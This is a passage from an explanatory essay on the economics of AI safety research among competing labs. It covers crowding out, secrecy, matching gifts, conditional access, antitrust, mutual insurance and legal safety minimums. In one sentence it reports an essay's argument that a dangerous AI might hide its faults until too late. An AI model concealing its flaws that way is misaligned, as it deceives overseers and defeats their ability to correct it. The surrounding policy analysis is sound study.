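Free safety work could also fail because laggards ignore it. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an essay posted on the EA Forum in 2026, makes this argument. "P(doom)" is a common name for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The essay has four premises:

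1. Labs with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Careful labs develop AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, careful labs adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers recommend.

Research showing the need for new safeguards therefore slows only the careful labs. Reckless labs pull ahead, attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their own research. According to the essay, this is worse than having little safety research, because with little research the careful labs would stay close enough to compete for the lead. The essay's best scenario combines strong research with rules that every lab has to follow.

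In a simple example, a careful lab and a careless lab compete, and only the lab that ends up leading can cause a catastrophe. A new safeguard halves the risk at any lab that uses it.

| | Chance that the careful lab leads | Risk if it leads | Risk if the careless lab leads | Overall risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No safeguard | 60% | 10% | 40% | 22% |
| Careful lab uses it without slowing | 60% | 5% | 40% | 19% |
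| Careful lab uses it and slows | 50% | 5% | 40% | 22.5% |
| Both labs use it and slow equally | 60% | 5% | 20% | 11% |

In the third row, the safeguard slightly increases the overall risk. It would have reduced the risk if the careful lab's chance of leading had fallen by less than about 9 percentage points. The result also assumes that only the leading lab can cause a catastrophe. If each lab could independently cause one, whether or not it led, the safeguard would cut the overall risk from 46 to 43 percent even if it slowed the careful lab.

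Here the careless lab has gained because the careful lab slowed down. The careless lab has not dropped any safety work or relied on the safeguard to take more risk. The offset rate does not describe this failure, because it measures how rivals respond when they use a gift.

The essay calls its second premise perhaps the weakest. In the premise's favour, safety checks use compute, and failed checks can mean retraining a model. Careful labs may also turn down profitable contracts. The essay cites the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which keeps federal contractors from using its products. But the essay also says the top labs have similar capabilities despite their differences in safety, so the predicted capability gap had not appeared when the essay was written.

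Free research that reveals a new danger may give a careful lab more work, while a free tool that makes existing checks easier lets it move faster. If the careful lab was already doing those checks and the careless lab was not, the tool narrows the gap between them.

The fourth premise is plausible for safeguards that make a product slower or less useful. It fits less well with what laggards have borrowed. xAI used Anthropic's sycophancy test, and DeepSeek used constitutional AI to improve its model. A donor can make wider adoption more likely by giving away work that takes few resources to use or that also improves the product, although laggards may then use the improvement to compete harder.

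The essay lists other ways it could be wrong, including that investors and business customers may prefer safer labs, and that unsafe labs may suffer setbacks that delay them more than precautions would have. It argues in response that customers care about problems such as data leaks, which may have little to do with catastrophe, and that a dangerous AI might hide its faults until it was too late for a setback to help. The essay recommends spending more on advocacy and policy, ideally without cutting research. It does not recommend keeping safety research secret, even if its argument is right.

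### Keeping safety research secret

A donor worried about crowding out could try to force rivals to do their own work by publishing nothing. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls this "safety hoarding" when a lab does it for commercial gain, and lists some possible benefits. Each rival would need its own safety team, which might understand the methods better and would use resources that could otherwise go to capabilities. Rivals might also make embarrassing but limited mistakes that create pressure for stricter rules. The essay's example is xAI's Grok chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler", which other labs' research might have prevented.

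But the offset rate already accounts for what rivals would have done without the gift, so if r is 0.6, giving still comes out 4 units ahead. Keeping finished research secret is safer only if r is above 1 or if a record of refusing help would make rivals invest more in later years. A lab with no safety staff may not hire any just because another lab keeps its research secret.

Secrecy also wastes scarce researchers' time. If a method takes 20 researchers a year to develop, five labs developing it separately need 100. Sharing it would free 80 of them for other work. Rivals that don't develop the method themselves release models that are less safe. According to the essay, outside researchers also have to guess what the labs already know, so they may repeat old work or ignore a problem because they assume a lab is handling it.

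Commercial motives make a policy of selective secrecy hard to trust. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) says that companies may avoid studying or publicising findings that could hurt sales or bring regulation. The closed-door essay cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals' models. The essay also describes interviews at self-driving car companies, where people treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage instead of something to share for the public good. It calls parts of its analysis speculative and suggests that lack of time may explain most unpublished safety work at AI labs.

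Some secrecy is justified for reasons unrelated to crowding out. A lab should not publish a working method for bypassing the safeguards on a widely available model, and it may need to withhold safety research that would also make rivals' models much more capable. It can still describe the danger, or share the details privately with developers that need to fix the same flaw.

### Matching what rivals do

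A donor can choose gifts that keep its rivals working on safety. Gifts that complement a rival's own safety work do this for labs that already have safety staff, but they do little for laggards without any, so a donor may also want to reward rivals for starting their own.

A donor can discourage rivals from cutting back by matching their contributions. In the standard model of shared goods, a gift of 10 units to a lone rival raises total safety only from 20 to 22. If the donor instead adds half a unit for every unit the rival provides, the rival still provides 20, the donor again gives 10, and the total is 30. Matching works because the rival would lose part of the gift by cutting back.

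A company that buys safety only to avoid its own losses would respond less well to matching, becoming safer but still cutting its own work. If a donor matches the low-cost lab's work unit for unit, the lab cuts its spending from 23 to 15, the donor also spends 15, and the lab's expected losses fall from 10 to 5. An unconditional gift of the same size would have left those losses at 10.

The main difficulty is deciding what to match. A rival could relabel product testing as safety work, or keep two teams on a job that needs one. Matching only work above last year's level would save money, but a rival that expected such an offer might first cut its safety work to lower the baseline. The donor would also need an auditor whom both companies trusted with confidential records, and it might be paying a competitor much richer than itself.

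A donor can avoid some of this by matching in kind. It could offer to run one new test on a rival's model for each test the rival designs and runs on the donor's, much as OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. The offer wouldn't work with a lagging lab that had nothing to exchange or didn't want a competitor examining its models.

### Access on conditions

A donor can also set conditions on the use of its work. It might offer its latest tests only to developers that publish their results and keep enough staff to act on them. This follows Buchanan's advice to help only those who make an effort. Requiring developers to publish their results would also make it harder for a laggard to use the donor's name to hide weak safety work.

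The American nuclear industry attaches a condition of this kind to insurance. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, grades them and collects good practices. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a company must belong to the institute to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, and the institute's inspections affect its premium. The institute relies mostly on peer pressure, but it is backed by a federal regulator that can revoke licences.

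Attaching conditions to a gift lowers the offset rate among companies that accept them, but companies that refuse get no benefit. If an unconditional tool would make each of five rivals 10 units safer before any offset, an offset rate of 0.6 leaves a total gain of 20 units. If a condition lowers the rate to 0.2, each rival that accepts becomes 8 units safer, so the total gain is 24 if three accept but only 16 if two do. Laggards are the most likely to refuse, and they may have the most to gain in safety.

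Conditions also work only on things the donor can withhold, such as a tool that runs on its own servers, a secret set of test questions or regular updates. Once the donor publishes an idea, rivals can use it without agreeing to anything. The donor may also be unwilling to carry out a threat to withhold help. If it discovered a flaw that could lead to a disaster at any lab, it would want even the least cooperative rival to have the fix. Conditions therefore suit routine tools better than urgent warnings.

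### What antitrust law allows

A lab can publish a tool without an agreement with its competitors, but matching schemes and joint conditions may need one, which brings in antitrust law. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal and weigh the benefits and harms of most others.

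Joint tests and shared research have benefits, so courts would probably weigh those benefits against any harm to competition instead of condemning the projects outright. A law that protects joint research also limits damages for qualifying projects, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. That exclusion could cover an agreement to pause development when a model fails a safety test, or to delay releases until every lab has finished a donated test. A lab that delayed on its own would avoid this problem, because the antitrust ban on restraining trade applies only to agreements.

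Felstead argues that fear of a lawsuit can stop projects that courts would have allowed. The fear has some basis. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a September 2026 lawsuit claimed the companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes structured safety talks instead.

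Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. A rival could make the same complaint if several leading labs shared a tool and set conditions that only large companies could meet. Many did want government guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department reviews a specific plan in advance. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than people arguing over an exemption suggest.

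### A shared insurer

A legal requirement could make every major developer pay for shared safety work without a private agreement. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes requiring the few most advanced developers to insure against specific catastrophes, with coverage of perhaps $2 billion or more each. Ideally they would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Because the mutual would pay for their accidents, it would have reason to fund safety research and inspect its members. Trout describes this as forcing the developers into a joint venture on safety research.

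Compulsory funding doesn't remove crowding out by itself, since the four rivals in the standard model would offset a small common fund by cutting their own contributions. But each contributes only 5.9 units, so if the fund charged each of them 20, they could not cut enough to offset it, and total safety would rise from 23.5 to 80. The fund would also collect from laggards that had been giving nothing.

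Insurance gives each company a separate reason to keep up its own safety work, because closing its safety team could raise its premium. On a $2 billion policy, for example, a premium of 10 percent instead of 6 percent would add $80 million a year. That could pay for a substantial safety team, but it might not deter a company that expected to earn billions by releasing a model early.

Insurance also creates moral hazard, so the proposal works only if the insurer's inspections and prices more than offset it. Trout would stop companies from meeting the requirement through insurers they own outright, because the largest developers could then insure themselves and change nothing. Ordinary insurers might refuse to cover much more than $500 million, so the government would have to press the developers to form a mutual or force insurers to offer coverage jointly.

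Even a well-designed mutual would leave some research unfunded, because it would have little reason to pay for speculative ways of building AI that had no bearing on its members' existing products. If courts held companies liable only for falling below normal industry practice, the mutual might even prefer that this practice not improve, because higher standards would expose its members to more claims. Trout therefore favours making developers liable for damage whether or not they were careless. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research. Nuclear plant owners created their own mutual only after the Three Mile Island accident, which happened even though the operators already had liability insurance from another company.

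### Legal minimum standards

Governments could also stop rivals from cutting their safety work below a fixed level. This would answer the uneven-adoption argument, since careless labs would have to use the same safeguards as careful ones. What the law measures would determine how much of a gift's value it preserves.

With no legal minimum, the low-cost lab, which pays 10 per unit of safety, responds to a filter worth 1 unit by cutting its own work from 2.30 units to 1.30. If the law required at least 2 units of in-house work, the lab would have 3 units in total, and its expected losses would fall from 10 to 5. The offset rate would drop from 1 to 0.2. But the rule would also make the lab keep doing work the filter might have made unnecessary.

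A rule about results avoids this duplication, but it lets the gift replace the rival's own work. If every lab had to reach 3 units by any means, the low-cost lab would spend 30 without the filter and 20 with it, and would be equally safe either way. The gift would improve safety only if the government raised the standard as compliance became cheaper. With the filter, the lab could reach 4 units for the original 30 and cut its expected losses to 1.8. A donor that wants its work to improve safety should therefore show regulators what standard labs can now afford to meet.

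Standards require inspectors who can tell real safety work from paperwork, and the standards may quickly become outdated. A national standard also doesn't bind foreign developers unless they sell in that country. If the least careful labs were abroad, the rules could slow only the domestic ones, and adoption would again be uneven.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States has so far relied on self-regulation for its major developers. The standards that companies promised under the White House accord are internal and voluntary, and Stan notes that the outside auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that can choose its own standard and later relax it can still cut its own safety investment when it receives a gift.

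A legal minimum for safety work would also leave labs free to use the added safety to go faster. In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a common rule on the pace of research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 54 to 4 percent even when every lab already devotes a quarter of its compute to safety.
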